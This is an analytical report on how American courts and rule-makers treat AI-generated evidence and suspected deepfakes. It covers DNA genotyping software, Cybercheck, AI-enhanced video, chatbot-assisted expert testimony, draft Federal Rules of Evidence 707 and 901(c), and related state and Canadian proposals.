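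The main training text for federal judges is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025), which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies published on 31 December 2025. It has new guides to AI, computer science and eyewitness identification. The previous edition had a guide to forensic identification that covered bite marks and limits on testimony, but most courts went on admitting forensic evidence much as before. The center also sends printed copies only to federal judges, while state judges hear most criminal cases.

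Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, warn judges not to treat AI as a single technique that one court can approve for everyone. Each program has its own purpose, data and design, so they expect courts to rule on each application and each use. Following that advice would stop judges from relying on precedent as they have with fingerprints, but it would require many more hearings, which busy courts may not hold, especially if the defence does not ask.

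A Stanford program that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis shows why testing matters. It seemed to do better than doctors, but outside researchers noticed that it rated patients as more likely to have the disease when their scans came from a portable machine. Hospitals use these machines on patients who are more likely to be ill, so the program had partly learned to recognise the equipment instead of the disease. A judge who looked only at its accuracy in the original tests would have missed the problem. Baker and Hobart doubt that outsiders can review a program credibly without access to the algorithm and its data.

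Training materials can also mislead. Baker and Hobart write that the FBI's face-recognition system has an 86% match rate when it returns at least 50 possible matches, and equate this figure with a "confidence threshold". But at least 49 of the candidates on a list of 50 are wrong, so one picked at random would be the right person less than 2% of the time.

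## How have courts treated software and AI findings so far?

American judges' rulings on software evidence have varied greatly with the kind of tool. They now admit specialised DNA programs almost routinely, but they have refused the evidence in the best-known cases on AI-enhanced video and on chatbots used by expert witnesses. Cybercheck, a police tool, helped convict people of murder before anyone in court had looked closely at how it worked.

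### DNA software and United States v. Gissantaner

Probabilistic genotyping has the longest record in court. The judge in *People v. Hillary* excluded a STRmix result in 2016 because the local laboratory had not validated the program. Five years later, a federal appeals court rejected much the same objection.

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) began with a quarrel between neighbours in Michigan. One of them told the police that Daniel Gissantaner, a convicted felon barred from having a gun, had one. Officers found a pistol in a chest belonging to his roommate and collected skin cells from it. An analyst at the state police laboratory concluded that the cells came from three people and entered the data into a program called STRmix. The program attributed 68% of the DNA to one person, 25% to another and 7%, or eight or nine cells, to the third. STRmix calculated that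 the mixture was 49 million times more probable if Gissantaner had contributed to it than if he had not.

The trial judge heard experts from both sides and appointed two more. Both court-appointed experts thought STRmix was reliable in general, but one doubted that it was reliable in this case. The judge excluded the result, mainly because the laboratory had not properly validated the software for such a complex sample, according to Duke Law's *Amicus Brief in Gissander* (2020). Prosecutors appealed before trial and won.

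The two courts disagreed about how much the Daubert factors demand. The trial judge asked whether anyone independent of the developer had tested STRmix adequately. The appeals judges asked whether a method *can* be tested, and held that arguments about how well someone has tested it are generally for the jury. Anyone with the program can test it by mixing the DNA of known people and seeing whom it includes as possible contributors. Almost any AI program would meet the testability standard, so it does little to separate a thoroughly tested program from one that nobody has tested.

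The appeals judges also held that peer review does not require independent authors, because the independence comes from the reviewers. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had covered STRmix, at least two of them by people who had no part in developing it. More than 45 of the country's roughly 200 forensic laboratories used it, which helped establish general acceptance.

To assess STRmix's error rate, the judges relied on a study of 300,000 people whose DNA was not in a mixture. STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of them, and most of the people it wrongly included had low likelihood ratios. The judges reasonably concluded that a ratio of 49 million was much less likely to be a wrong inclusion than a ratio of 100. But even if none of the 300,000 had scored that high, the study could show only that such errors happen less than about 1 time in 100,000. Any claim of a lower error rate depends on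 STRmix's own statistical model, and the study did not cover mistakes in handling the sample.

The appeals judges also read the laboratory's records differently from the trial judge. The laboratory had tested one mixture in which the smallest contributor supplied 4% of the DNA, and another in which the smallest contributor supplied about half as much DNA as the third contributor in this case. The trial judge objected that the laboratory had not reported the likelihood ratios and false-positive rates from its tests on similar mixtures. The government had offered more data, but the judge declined it. The appeals judges thought the defence could raise any missing figures in cross-examination. Jurors would then have to weigh the result without the figures most relevant to it.

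A program can measure a small share of DNA well and still be poor at identifying whose it is, just as a reader can see that a word is faint without being able to make it out. This weakens another argument in the ruling. The judges found it puzzling that anyone would trust STRmix's estimate that the third person left 7% of the DNA, and then doubt the program's result because the share was so small.

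The judges recognised that the small amount of DNA could help Gissantaner. Eight or nine cells might have reached the gun through a handshake with his roommate, and a likelihood ratio does not show how the DNA got there.

Another court applied the ruling to a similar dispute in *United States v. Carney*. According to Midpage's case summary, the defendant objected that a laboratory had not validated its software for complex mixtures under 2020 standards. The court held that such concerns affect the weight of the evidence but are not a reason to exclude it.

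### TrueAllele in 2026

In March 2026 a second appeals court, the Third Circuit, approved a rival program, TrueAllele, in *United States v. Anderson*. Pennsylvania police had found a gun and Hunter Anderson's ID in a bag in the bedroom where he was. The state laboratory could not determine whether his DNA was on the gun. Police then sent the lab's data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion.

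The trial judge held a two-day hearing. The government presented 42 validation studies, eight of which were peer-reviewed. Its expert, the company's founder, had co-written seven of those eight. The appeals judges thought this hardly affected admissibility and that Anderson's lawyer could have raised it in cross-examination. They also refused Anderson's demand for the source code, noting that the government had offered his lawyers a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles to try on it.

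The founder cited a 2014 study, done with Virginia's forensic laboratory, that found a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. He estimated that people comparing DNA by hand make false matches 2% to 6% of the time. For a likelihood ratio as high as Anderson's, he put the chance of error at about 1 in 146 trillion.

That last figure cannot account for the chance of a mix-up in the state laboratory, because Cybergenetics never handled the biological material. The company had run the same data through five unaffiliated programs and got similar ratios, which is good evidence against a fault specific to TrueAllele. But a laboratory mistake in the data would have affected the results of all six programs. That risk probably mattered little for Anderson, whose ID was in the bag with the gun.

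Anderson's experts also testified that computer scientists and software engineers do not generally accept TrueAllele. The judges replied that the relevant field was forensic DNA identification. The choice of field largely decides whether a tool counts as generally accepted, because people who use it in their daily work have usually accepted it already.

The Ninth Circuit had been less willing to trust such software in *United States v. Russell* (2024), where a trial judge had not held a hearing on STRmix. The court relied largely on a draft NIST report that raised concerns about a lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. The Third Circuit was not persuaded, partly because NIST removed those concerns from its final report. The final report still states that too little data is public for outsiders to assess these programs independently.

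Anderson had pleaded guilty while keeping his right to appeal on this point, so no jury decided how much weight to give a ratio of 11.5 trillion.

### Cybercheck

Cybercheck reached juries with far less evidence of its reliability than STRmix or TrueAllele. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) reports that a small Canadian company, Global Intelligence, sold the tool to American police for as little as $309 a case. The company claims that its algorithms can place a person at a past time and location using only public information, by detecting wireless networks that the person's "cyber profile" (names, email addresses and other identifiers) has interacted with. Each report gives an accuracy percentage, but the founder, Adam Mosher, has testified that the system does not record where its data came from or how it calculated that percentage.

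In two murder trials in Summit County, Ohio, defence lawyers did not challenge the evidence. The defendants, Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black, were both found guilty, and an appeals court upheld the convictions. At Black's trial in November 2022, Mosher testified that only one of about 2,900 location searches had proved wrong. But Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation, one of his customers, asked an email provider about an account that Cybercheck had linked to a suspect, and learned that the account had never existed.

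Cybercheck's weakness became obvious in the case of Phillip Mendoza, whom prosecutors charged with killing a toddler in a shooting on 2 August 2020. Someone in the police department had apparently typed 20 August by mistake, and Cybercheck still placed Mendoza at the scene on that date, with a stated accuracy of 93.13%. A later report gave the right date and was otherwise identical, including the time of day and the wireless devices. The company stood by both reports and said it was not uncommon to find the same profile and device at a location on another date.

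If Cybercheck would have produced the same report whatever date the police entered, its likelihood ratio for the night of the shooting was 1, and the report was not evidence of what happened that night. Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, asked for a Daubert hearing, and prosecutors withdrew the evidence two days before the hearing. Mendoza later pleaded guilty. The prosecutor's office says that in the cases that went to trial, detectives had independently found some of what Cybercheck reported. The convictions may have been sound, but nobody knows how much the reports influenced the jurors.

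By the time of Wired's investigation, Cybercheck had faced only one Daubert hearing, in Texas. A Cybercheck report, with a stated accuracy of 97.25%, placed Sergio Cerna's profile on a wireless printer near a murder victim's body. Prosecutors gave up on the report halfway through the hearing, when nobody could locate the printer, and a jury convicted Cerna without it. In New York, a judge barred Cybercheck in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

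Several Ohio judges also tried to keep Cybercheck out unless the company disclosed its software, but two of these rulings failed on appeal for reasons unrelated to whether the tool works. In *State v. Carr* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2024), the trial judge gave prosecutors 48 hours to hand over material that only the company held, then excluded the evidence when they did not. The appeals judges said this was too severe because the trial judge could have postponed the trial, and the defence had neither subpoenaed the company nor asked for a Daubert hearing. They did not decide whether a company that makes a tool only for police should count as part of the state when defendants ask for its data.

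A week later, in *State v. Rankin*, the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed another exclusion because the trial judge had tried to reproduce Cybercheck's results on Google and put images from the search in the order. It held that a trial judge has no authority to investigate the facts independently. Judges in the Ohio cases had good reason to be suspicious, but a defendant who wants to test such a tool still has to request the right kind of hearing early enough.

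### AI-enhanced video: State v. Puloka

In *State v. Puloka*, the defence wanted to show the jury a video enhanced by an AI program. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges in Washington state over a 2021 shooting that a bystander had filmed on a smartphone. The original ten-second clip was already in evidence, but Puloka's expert considered it too blurred and offered the enhanced version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*.

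According to Mondaq's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the prosecution's expert objected that the program had added 16 times as many pixels as the original contained and had altered shapes and colours. More than nine-tenths of the pixels in the new version were therefore the program's estimates. Enlarging any picture requires some estimation, so this does not by itself prove that the video was misleading. But a program cannot recover details the camera never recorded. It can only make faint details easier to see or fill gaps with details that look plausible, and a juror cannot tell which it has done.

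Washington uses the Frye test, so Judge Leroy McCullogh had to decide which field's acceptance of the software counted. The Topaz Labs program was popular among film-makers, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that he chose forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. He also feared a time-consuming "trial within a trial" about the program's methods, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024).

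The judges in *Puloka* and *Anderson* both assessed software by whether forensic specialists accepted it. This helped the prosecution in *Anderson*, where DNA laboratories had adopted the software, and hurt the defence in *Puloka*, where the software came from outside forensic work. If other judges do the same, police tools will tend to have an advantage over general commercial ones, since police laboratories make up much of the field that has to accept them. Excluding the enhanced video probably did little harm to Puloka's defence, as the jury could still watch the original.

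### Chatbots: Matter of Weber and Kohls v. Ellison

The first prominent ruling on chatbot evidence was *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a trustee's accounts in the Saratoga County Surrogate's Court. Charles Ranson, an expert on damages, had used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check his calculations, but he could not remember what he had asked it, name its sources or explain how it worked.

Judge Jonathan Schopf tested Copilot himself by asking it, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, by Bond, Schoeneck & King, the law firm that represented the trustee, gives the answers as $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000, none of which matched Ranson's figure.

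The answers differed by only about 0.3%, which would rarely matter in a damages claim. The test measured whether Copilot was consistent, but a program can give the same wrong answer every time. Schopf could have learned more by comparing its answers with a calculation from the fund's published returns. He also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, but its answer could hardly settle the question.

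The judge had already found Ranson's evidence not credible for other reasons, so the case does not show that using a chatbot is enough to discredit an expert. Its lasting contribution is a procedure that, according to the law firm Hodgson Russ, requires lawyers to disclose an expert's use of AI in preparing an opinion and to be ready to prove at a Frye hearing that AI is generally accepted in the relevant field. General acceptance may become easy to prove as more accountants use chatbots for such calculations.

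Schopf's experiment resembles the Google searches that led the Ohio appeals court to reverse the judge in *Rankin*. A judge who tests a program from the bench gives neither side a fair chance to question the method. Having an expert run the test and present the results as evidence would be safer.

The chatbot's mistakes were easy to spot in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal case in Minnesota in which opponents of a state law against political deepfakes tried to block it. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Hancock had drafted it with help from GPT-4o, and Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) notes the irony of using an AI tool to explain the dangers of AI. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong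 authors for a third. According to Government Technology, Hancock explained that the chatbot had apparently taken the word "cite" in his draft as an instruction.

Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration even though she accepted that Hancock was qualified and Ellison had offered a corrected version. Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* reports that she did not fault him for using AI, which she thought could improve legal practice. She objected to experts who "abdicate their independent judgment". The invented articles showed that Hancock had not checked his sources when he was asking the court to rely on his care, though they did not show that he was wrong about deepfakes.

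Both cases involved chatbots from 2024, so they are poor evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. The courts' reasoning is likely to stay relevant longer, because it concerns what the expert knew and checked.

### What best predicts admission?

The table compares the findings whose treatment is clearest.

| Finding | Evidence of accuracy offered | Error that a lay person could see | Result |
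|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix in *Gissantaner* | More than 50 peer-reviewed articles | None | Admitted on appeal |
| TrueAllele in *Anderson* | 42 validation studies | None | Admitted |
| Cybercheck at Black's trial | The founder's testimony | None raised in court | Admitted without challenge |
| Cybercheck in Mendoza's case | No hearing took place | Same result for two dates | Prosecutors withdrew it |
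| Enhanced video in *Puloka* | No review by forensic video experts | Altered shapes and colours | Excluded |
| Copilot in *Weber* | None | Three different answers | Judge rejected the expert |
| GPT-4o in *Kohls* | None | Invented articles | Excluded |

A sponsoring expert made little difference, because nearly every finding had one. Familiarity with a tool helped only if it came from forensic work. Many more people have used Copilot or ChatGPT than STRmix, but that did not reassure judges.

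A vendor's validation studies seem to matter once someone demands proof, and they are the clearest difference between the DNA programs and Cybercheck. But the programs with many studies are also widely used by laboratories and have been approved by earlier judges, so it is unclear from these cases which of the three factors matters most. Each admission can also help a program get admitted again. The Third Circuit counted in TrueAllele's favour that courts had already admitted it in 37 American cases, though some of those courts may have relied on one another or applied a looser test.

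Visible error was the best predictor of whether a court excluded a finding, but it can be a poor guide to how wrong the finding is. Copilot's answers differed only slightly from one another, while a badly chosen setting in a DNA program could change a likelihood ratio many times over without anything in the output looking wrong. Judges may therefore catch invented citations but miss a face-recognition threshold that is too loose.

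The best predictor of whether a court admits software evidence may be whether the defence objects. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Summit County, where the tool, vendor and prosecutors were the same across cases. Juries heard Cybercheck evidence when the defence did not challenge it. When defence lawyer Malarcik asked for a hearing, prosecutors withdrew the evidence, and they also withdrew it in three other cases involving four men accused of murder. Damaging information about Cybercheck came out between the trials and the withdrawals, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that admission depends more on the defence lawyer than on the software.

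### Evidence that nobody contests

Published opinions mostly record disputes, so they are a biased sample of how courts treat AI. The sample is also small. The Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports a search of two legal databases for federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authenticating evidence by showing that a process or system "produces an accurate result". The search found only 19 opinions, 12 civil and seven criminal. Across all 19, the evidence was admissible or potentially admissible in 12 and inadmissible in seven.

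Most of the evidence came from phones, computers, GPS devices and similar electronics. AI played a part in just one case, *Gogic*, where its role in the intercepted messages was only alleged. The party offering the evidence relied on the rule in two cases. In the others, the judge or the opponent usually raised it. Printouts that both sides accept seldom lead to written opinions, so the 12 to seven split does not show how often machine evidence succeeds.

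Rouse, in *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology*, estimates that police use face recognition in tens or hundreds of thousands of investigations a year. Yet in the 24 years after an American police force first adopted it, appellate courts examined it in only three decisions, none of which assessed its reliability. In one of them, a Maryland court reasoned in 2017 that reliability did not matter because the match only guided investigators and was not evidence at trial.

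Rouse calls the usual practice "witness-washing". An officer runs an image through a facial recognition program, puts one of the faces it returns into a photo line-up, and shows the line-up to a witness. If the witness picks that face, prosecutors present an ordinary eyewitness identification and never mention the search. In 2023 this process led Detroit police to arrest Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and the victim had not described a pregnant woman. Prosecutors dropped the case a month later.

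A jury that hears only from the witness will treat the identification as independent evidence. But the program selected that face because it resembled the culprit, and the resemblance can mislead a witness just as it can mislead a police reviewer. A jury that doesn't know about the search cannot take this into account.

Some disputes over face recognition arise earlier, when police use a match to get a search warrant. Cyber Daily reports that an Ohio judge threw out evidence in a murder case, including what police believed was the murder weapon, because the warrant had relied on a match from Clearview AI. Clearview says its matches are not admissible in court. Prosecutors sought to appeal, and without the evidence they were likely to lose their case against the only suspect.

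## What new rules are proposed for AI evidence and suspected fakes?

Rule 702 does not clearly cover AI findings that a party presents without an expert. Since 2023 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been working on two draft rules, neither of which is in force. Rule 707 would cover findings that a party openly attributes to AI, and Rule 901(c) would cover recordings and documents that the other side suspects are fake.

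### Draft Rule 707

The committee considered changing Rule 702. Furman reports that the committee decided against this because it had amended the rule in 2023, and because a part about machines would fit badly in a rule that covers every kind of expert. It instead wrote a separate rule and published it for comment in August 2025.

Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarises that version, which applied to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if the same finding would be expert testimony coming from a person. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702. A prosecutor could no longer show the jury a face-recognition match with only a certificate, and would have to show that the program was probably reliable for the photograph and gallery used in that search.

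Of the 59 written comments the committee received by its deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. In May 2026 the committee settled on a redraft.

| | August 2025 draft | May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence | Evidence that AI produced |
| Expert to show reliability | Not required | Ordinarily required, but a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances |
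| Notice to the other side | Discussed only in the explanatory note | Required by the rule |
| Exception | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps |

The redraft uses the definition of AI in a 2020 federal law, which describes a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. The definition doesn't require the system to learn from data, so a lawyer could argue that it covers STRmix, which applies a statistical model. The Justice Department uses a different definition, and its representative on the committee, Elizabeth Shapiro, worried about the many tools that mix AI with other technology.

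Police use software from the company Cellebrite to copy the contents of phones. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that a plain copy may not need an expert, but that an AI tool that infers the key contacts from the messages is doing an analyst's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, made the same distinction.

A note attached to the redraft lists what a judge would usually consider:

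- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it
- whether the opposing party knows as much about how the system works as it would about a human expert's reasoning

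Cybercheck would probably have failed on most of these points, since it kept no record of where its data came from. The list would also lead judges away from the reasoning in *Gissantaner*, where the appeals court asked mainly whether anyone *could* test the DNA software. Under the note, a judge would ask whether someone *had* tested the software in similar conditions, which is closer to what the trial judge in that case wanted to know.

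The false-positive rate is not on the list, although it largely determines how much weight a match deserves. Error rates do come up elsewhere in the note. A party without an expert might rely on convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. Similar tests could justify admitting evidence from a system whose reasoning nobody can explain, provided that an expert describes how its developers trained it. Without such proof, the judge should usually exclude that evidence.

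That order of priorities is sensible because a program can be accurate or explainable without being both. An explanation that satisfies a judge may be no better a guide to accuracy than one that satisfies a juror.

The note also recommends that judges consider warning jurors that machine output can be wrong, to make up for the lack of cross-examination. The warning would help only if jurors can act on it, which experiments can test.

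### Objections to Rule 707

The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. Shapiro argued that AI evidence offered without an expert has not yet been a problem in court, and that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied in their comments that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. Owens said that federal defenders already see it.

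Neither side has produced a count, and published opinions cannot settle this disagreement because they leave out evidence that nobody contests. The defenders are better placed to notice such evidence, since prosecutors offer it against their clients. The department also has an interest in keeping the rules as they are.

The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Setting out how to present AI findings without an expert could lead parties to do so more often, if only because experts are expensive. By contrast, the American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards that apply to human experts, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

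The redraft partly meets the foundation's objection by ordinarily requiring an expert, but the expert has to satisfy the judge, not the jury. Roth assumed that the words "provide an expert" would sometimes allow a written statement. The committee had considered also requiring an expert to testify at trial, which would have done little more than repeat Rule 702. It preferred to leave room for systems whose test results are good enough without that testimony.

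Jurors could therefore receive an AI finding with no witness who can explain its limits. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, asked the committee to examine whether anyone can properly test such evidence at trial. The answer matters most to defendants who cannot afford their own expert.

In written testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gathered for a January hearing, some critics urged the committee to write standards for machines instead of asking judges to adapt a rule about human experts. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, who drafts its proposals, had warned that separate standards could create a "confusing system", because an expert who relied on AI would have to satisfy one set for the program and another for the opinion. The redraft compromises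 by keeping the old requirements in the rule and putting the questions about training data and audits in the note. Judges do not have to follow a note, and many were slow to follow the notes on Rule 702.

### Bellin's alternative

Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to treat AI statements as hearsay would exclude them by default. Under Rule 707, by contrast, a judge would first have to decide whether a finding resembles expert testimony. That is easy for a face comparison but harder when a chatbot reads the witness statements and concludes that the defendant is lying, because ordinary people draw such conclusions too. A judge who saw this as an everyday opinion might hold that Rule 707 did not apply.

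This default treats a program with one false match in 10,000 the same as a chatbot that nobody has tested. Some of the exceptions would make the wrong distinctions. One admits records that a business makes routinely, unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. Output from a poor program that a police contractor ran every day might qualify, while output from an excellent one that a university laboratory ran for a single case might not.

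Bellin's approach would also need a definition of AI, or it would cover thermometers and radar guns, so it does not avoid the dispute that has slowed Rule 707. Its advantage is greatest for chatbots, where there is usually no error rate for a judge to examine and exclusion is a reasonable default. The two could work together, with Rule 707 applied to programs that compare faces, voices or bullets, because those can be tested on known cases.

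### Draft Rule 901(c)

Rule 707 would not help against a party who presents a fabricated video as genuine, since that party will not admit that AI produced it. The low standard for authentication is weak protection, because a witness can meet it by recognising the people in a video. Even an honest witness could recognise a familiar face in a good fake. Capra pointed out that such testimony would send a convincing fake to the jury.

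Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item of evidence must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If the challenger does this, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The challenger normally has to give notice before trial. Even if the judge admits the item, the challenger can still argue to the jury that it is fake, just as a defendant can argue that police forced a confession the judge has admitted.

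Suppose a prosecutor has a phone video of an assault, and a friend of the defendant identifies him in it. Today that would normally be enough for the video to reach the jury. Under the draft, if the defendant showed that the file came from an anonymous account and that his own phone was 30 miles away at the time, the prosecutor would need stronger evidence than the friend's identification, such as the phone that made the recording or footage from another camera.

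Capra told the committee about two cases the draft would have changed. In Virginia, a federal court let a witness's testimony authenticate a video despite a credible claim that it was a deepfake. In New York, an appeals court excluded a video as a suspected deepfake, and a dissenting judge complained that parties would now have to prove every recording was real. The draft would have required more proof that the Virginia video was authentic, and it would have made the opponent of the New York video first produce evidence that it was fake.

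Shapiro asked how the victim of a good fake could take the first step and produce evidence that it is fake, if nobody can detect it. Capra answered that the circumstances often show that a file is fake, for instance the device on which it first appeared. Furman worried instead that the first step might be too easy, because a defendant could simply swear that he was not the man in the video.

These objections describe the same problem. An innocent person facing a perfect fake may be able to offer only a denial, which a guilty person facing a real recording can also offer. If judges accept a sworn denial as enough, the first step will screen out almost nobody, but if they require more, it will fail some of the people it should protect. The draft note leaves the choice to the judge.

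Several committee members doubted that deepfakes need a special rule. Courts have dealt with forged signatures for centuries, and offering fake evidence is a crime. Furman replied that deepfakes, unlike older forgeries, are easy to make, hard to detect and, when jurors can see or hear them, hard to disregard.

### Can software detect the fakes?

A reliable detector would solve most of these problems, but Capra told the committee that even the companies that build AI tools cannot supply one. Loriggio (2026), in *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'*, reports that Maura Grossman's Canadian research team is building a free tool in which several detection algorithms vote on whether AI generated an item. Grossman tried it twice in real situations, and both times the algorithms' results conflicted too much to be useful.

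If few of the videos offered in court are fake, even a fairly good detector would flag mostly genuine ones. Suppose it flags 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos, and that 1 in 100 videos offered in court is fake. Out of 1,000 videos, it would flag 9 of the 10 fakes and 99 of the 990 genuine ones, so only about 8% of the flagged videos would be fake. A judge should treat a flag as a reason to look further. A detector's result is also AI evidence, and the party relying on it would have to show that it is reliable.

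### The judges' survey and Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

The committee hesitated over Rule 901(c) mainly because it had found few cases. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked every federal trial judge about deepfakes, and 931 (45%) replied. Of these, 15 (1.6%) had faced a deepfake challenge. Among those who had not, 82% said they would want some initial evidence before considering one, as the draft would require, and a narrow majority thought the rules should change.

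One survey response described a defendant who pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating a recording that had led to someone else's indictment. The deepfake issue came up only at sentencing. Furman expected the problem to appear more often in state courts, particularly in family cases. The Justice Department has been preparing a survey of administrative law judges, who decide government benefits claims, many of them brought by people without lawyers.

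The best-known American example is *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in state court in Alameda County, California. The plaintiffs, who represented themselves, submitted a video that appeared to show a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness spoke in a monotone, had an oddly blank face and kept repeating the same expressions. She concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, and she refused.

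Dismissal was a severe penalty that gives litigants a strong reason not to try the same thing. But the judge caught this fake because it was a poor one, much as judges have caught chatbot use through citations to nonexistent articles. Video generators have improved since then, so the signs she relied on are becoming less useful. Rule 901(c) would not have helped her spot the fake, because it would apply only when a party challenges an item. A judge who became suspicious without a challenge would still have to use existing powers.

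### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also make it easier to deny real evidence. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. Furman's committee discussed a criminal case in which the defendant said a video of him committing a sexual assault was a deepfake. The court treated the claim as a question of weight for the jury.

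The first step of Rule 901(c) would stop a party from making an opponent pay to prove a recording is real just by calling it fake. It would not stop jurors from becoming suspicious of recordings in general, and the draft note relies on existing rules for that. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court approved a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York set aside a judgment for the defence after its lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

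Experiments on voters suggest that general warnings about deepfakes do harm. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow report two online experiments in which some participants received a warning about deepfakes before watching political videos. The warnings did not help people tell real videos from manipulated ones, and made them more likely to think that the videos were fake, including the real ones. In a trial, this blanket scepticism would help whichever side a genuine recording hurt.

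Evidence about false denials is more reassuring. *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested what happens when a politician falsely dismisses a real scandal as misinformation. The denial won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but the researchers found no such benefit among people who had seen it on video. The participants may have trusted video more than people do now, after several years of better fakes.

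Neither study involved jurors, who hear from witnesses, see other evidence and discuss what they have seen. A juror may also take a warning more seriously when it comes from a judge. Until someone tests these warnings in a mock trial, it is safer for judges to discuss fabrication only when a party has evidence that a particular item is fake.

The warning suggested in the note to Rule 707 might lead jurors to give less weight to a good face match, just as deepfake warnings lowered trust in real videos. This is a risk because jurors would hear the warning only about AI evidence that a judge had already found reliable.

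### Where the federal drafts stand

In May 2026 the committee decided not to move either draft forward, and it reported this to its parent committee, which met in June. It planned to discuss both rules with AI specialists and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists for 15 October in Boston.

Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the proposed rules. It cites concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. Even if the committee revives Rule 707, it must publish the new version for another round of comments. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

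Delay has some advantages. The definition of AI in a rule that takes effect in 2029 may seem outdated by then, and the committee will have more time to see how often the problem arises. It could also collect examples from public defenders, who see the evidence even when no judge writes about it.

### Louisiana and California

States can act before the federal committee does. In 2025 Louisiana passed a law that requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that their evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer can therefore get in trouble for offering an item they should have known was fake. The general rules of professional conduct prohibit lawyers only from *knowingly* offering false evidence. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Experts Weigh Rule Changes for Deepfake Evidence* mentions a commentator who would extend those rules to evidence that lawyers should have known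 was false.

The Louisiana law puts the duty on lawyers, who can question the client, ask for the original device and see the other files on it. Its weakness is that it doesn't cover people without lawyers, such as the plaintiffs in *Mendones*. Such people may be more likely to submit a fake, because they risk no professional penalty and have nobody to warn them.

California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have required the body that makes rules for the state's courts to study AI evidence and write any rules it thought necessary, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Expert groups in California, New York and Texas have studied deepfake evidence, and each suggested that the courts should take the lead for now, according to Esquire Deposition Solutions. *Mendones* shows that a California judge can already punish a party for submitting a fake if she detects it.

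### Canada

Ontario's draft civil rules go further than the federal committee by covering both AI evidence and suspected fakes. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, describes the draft, which is from a committee that Justice Peter Lauwers chairs. When a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, a court may require it to identify the system, the training data, the inputs and prompts, and the proof that the system is valid and reliable. This puts the burden on the party relying on the AI, whereas English courts start by presuming that a computer was working properly.

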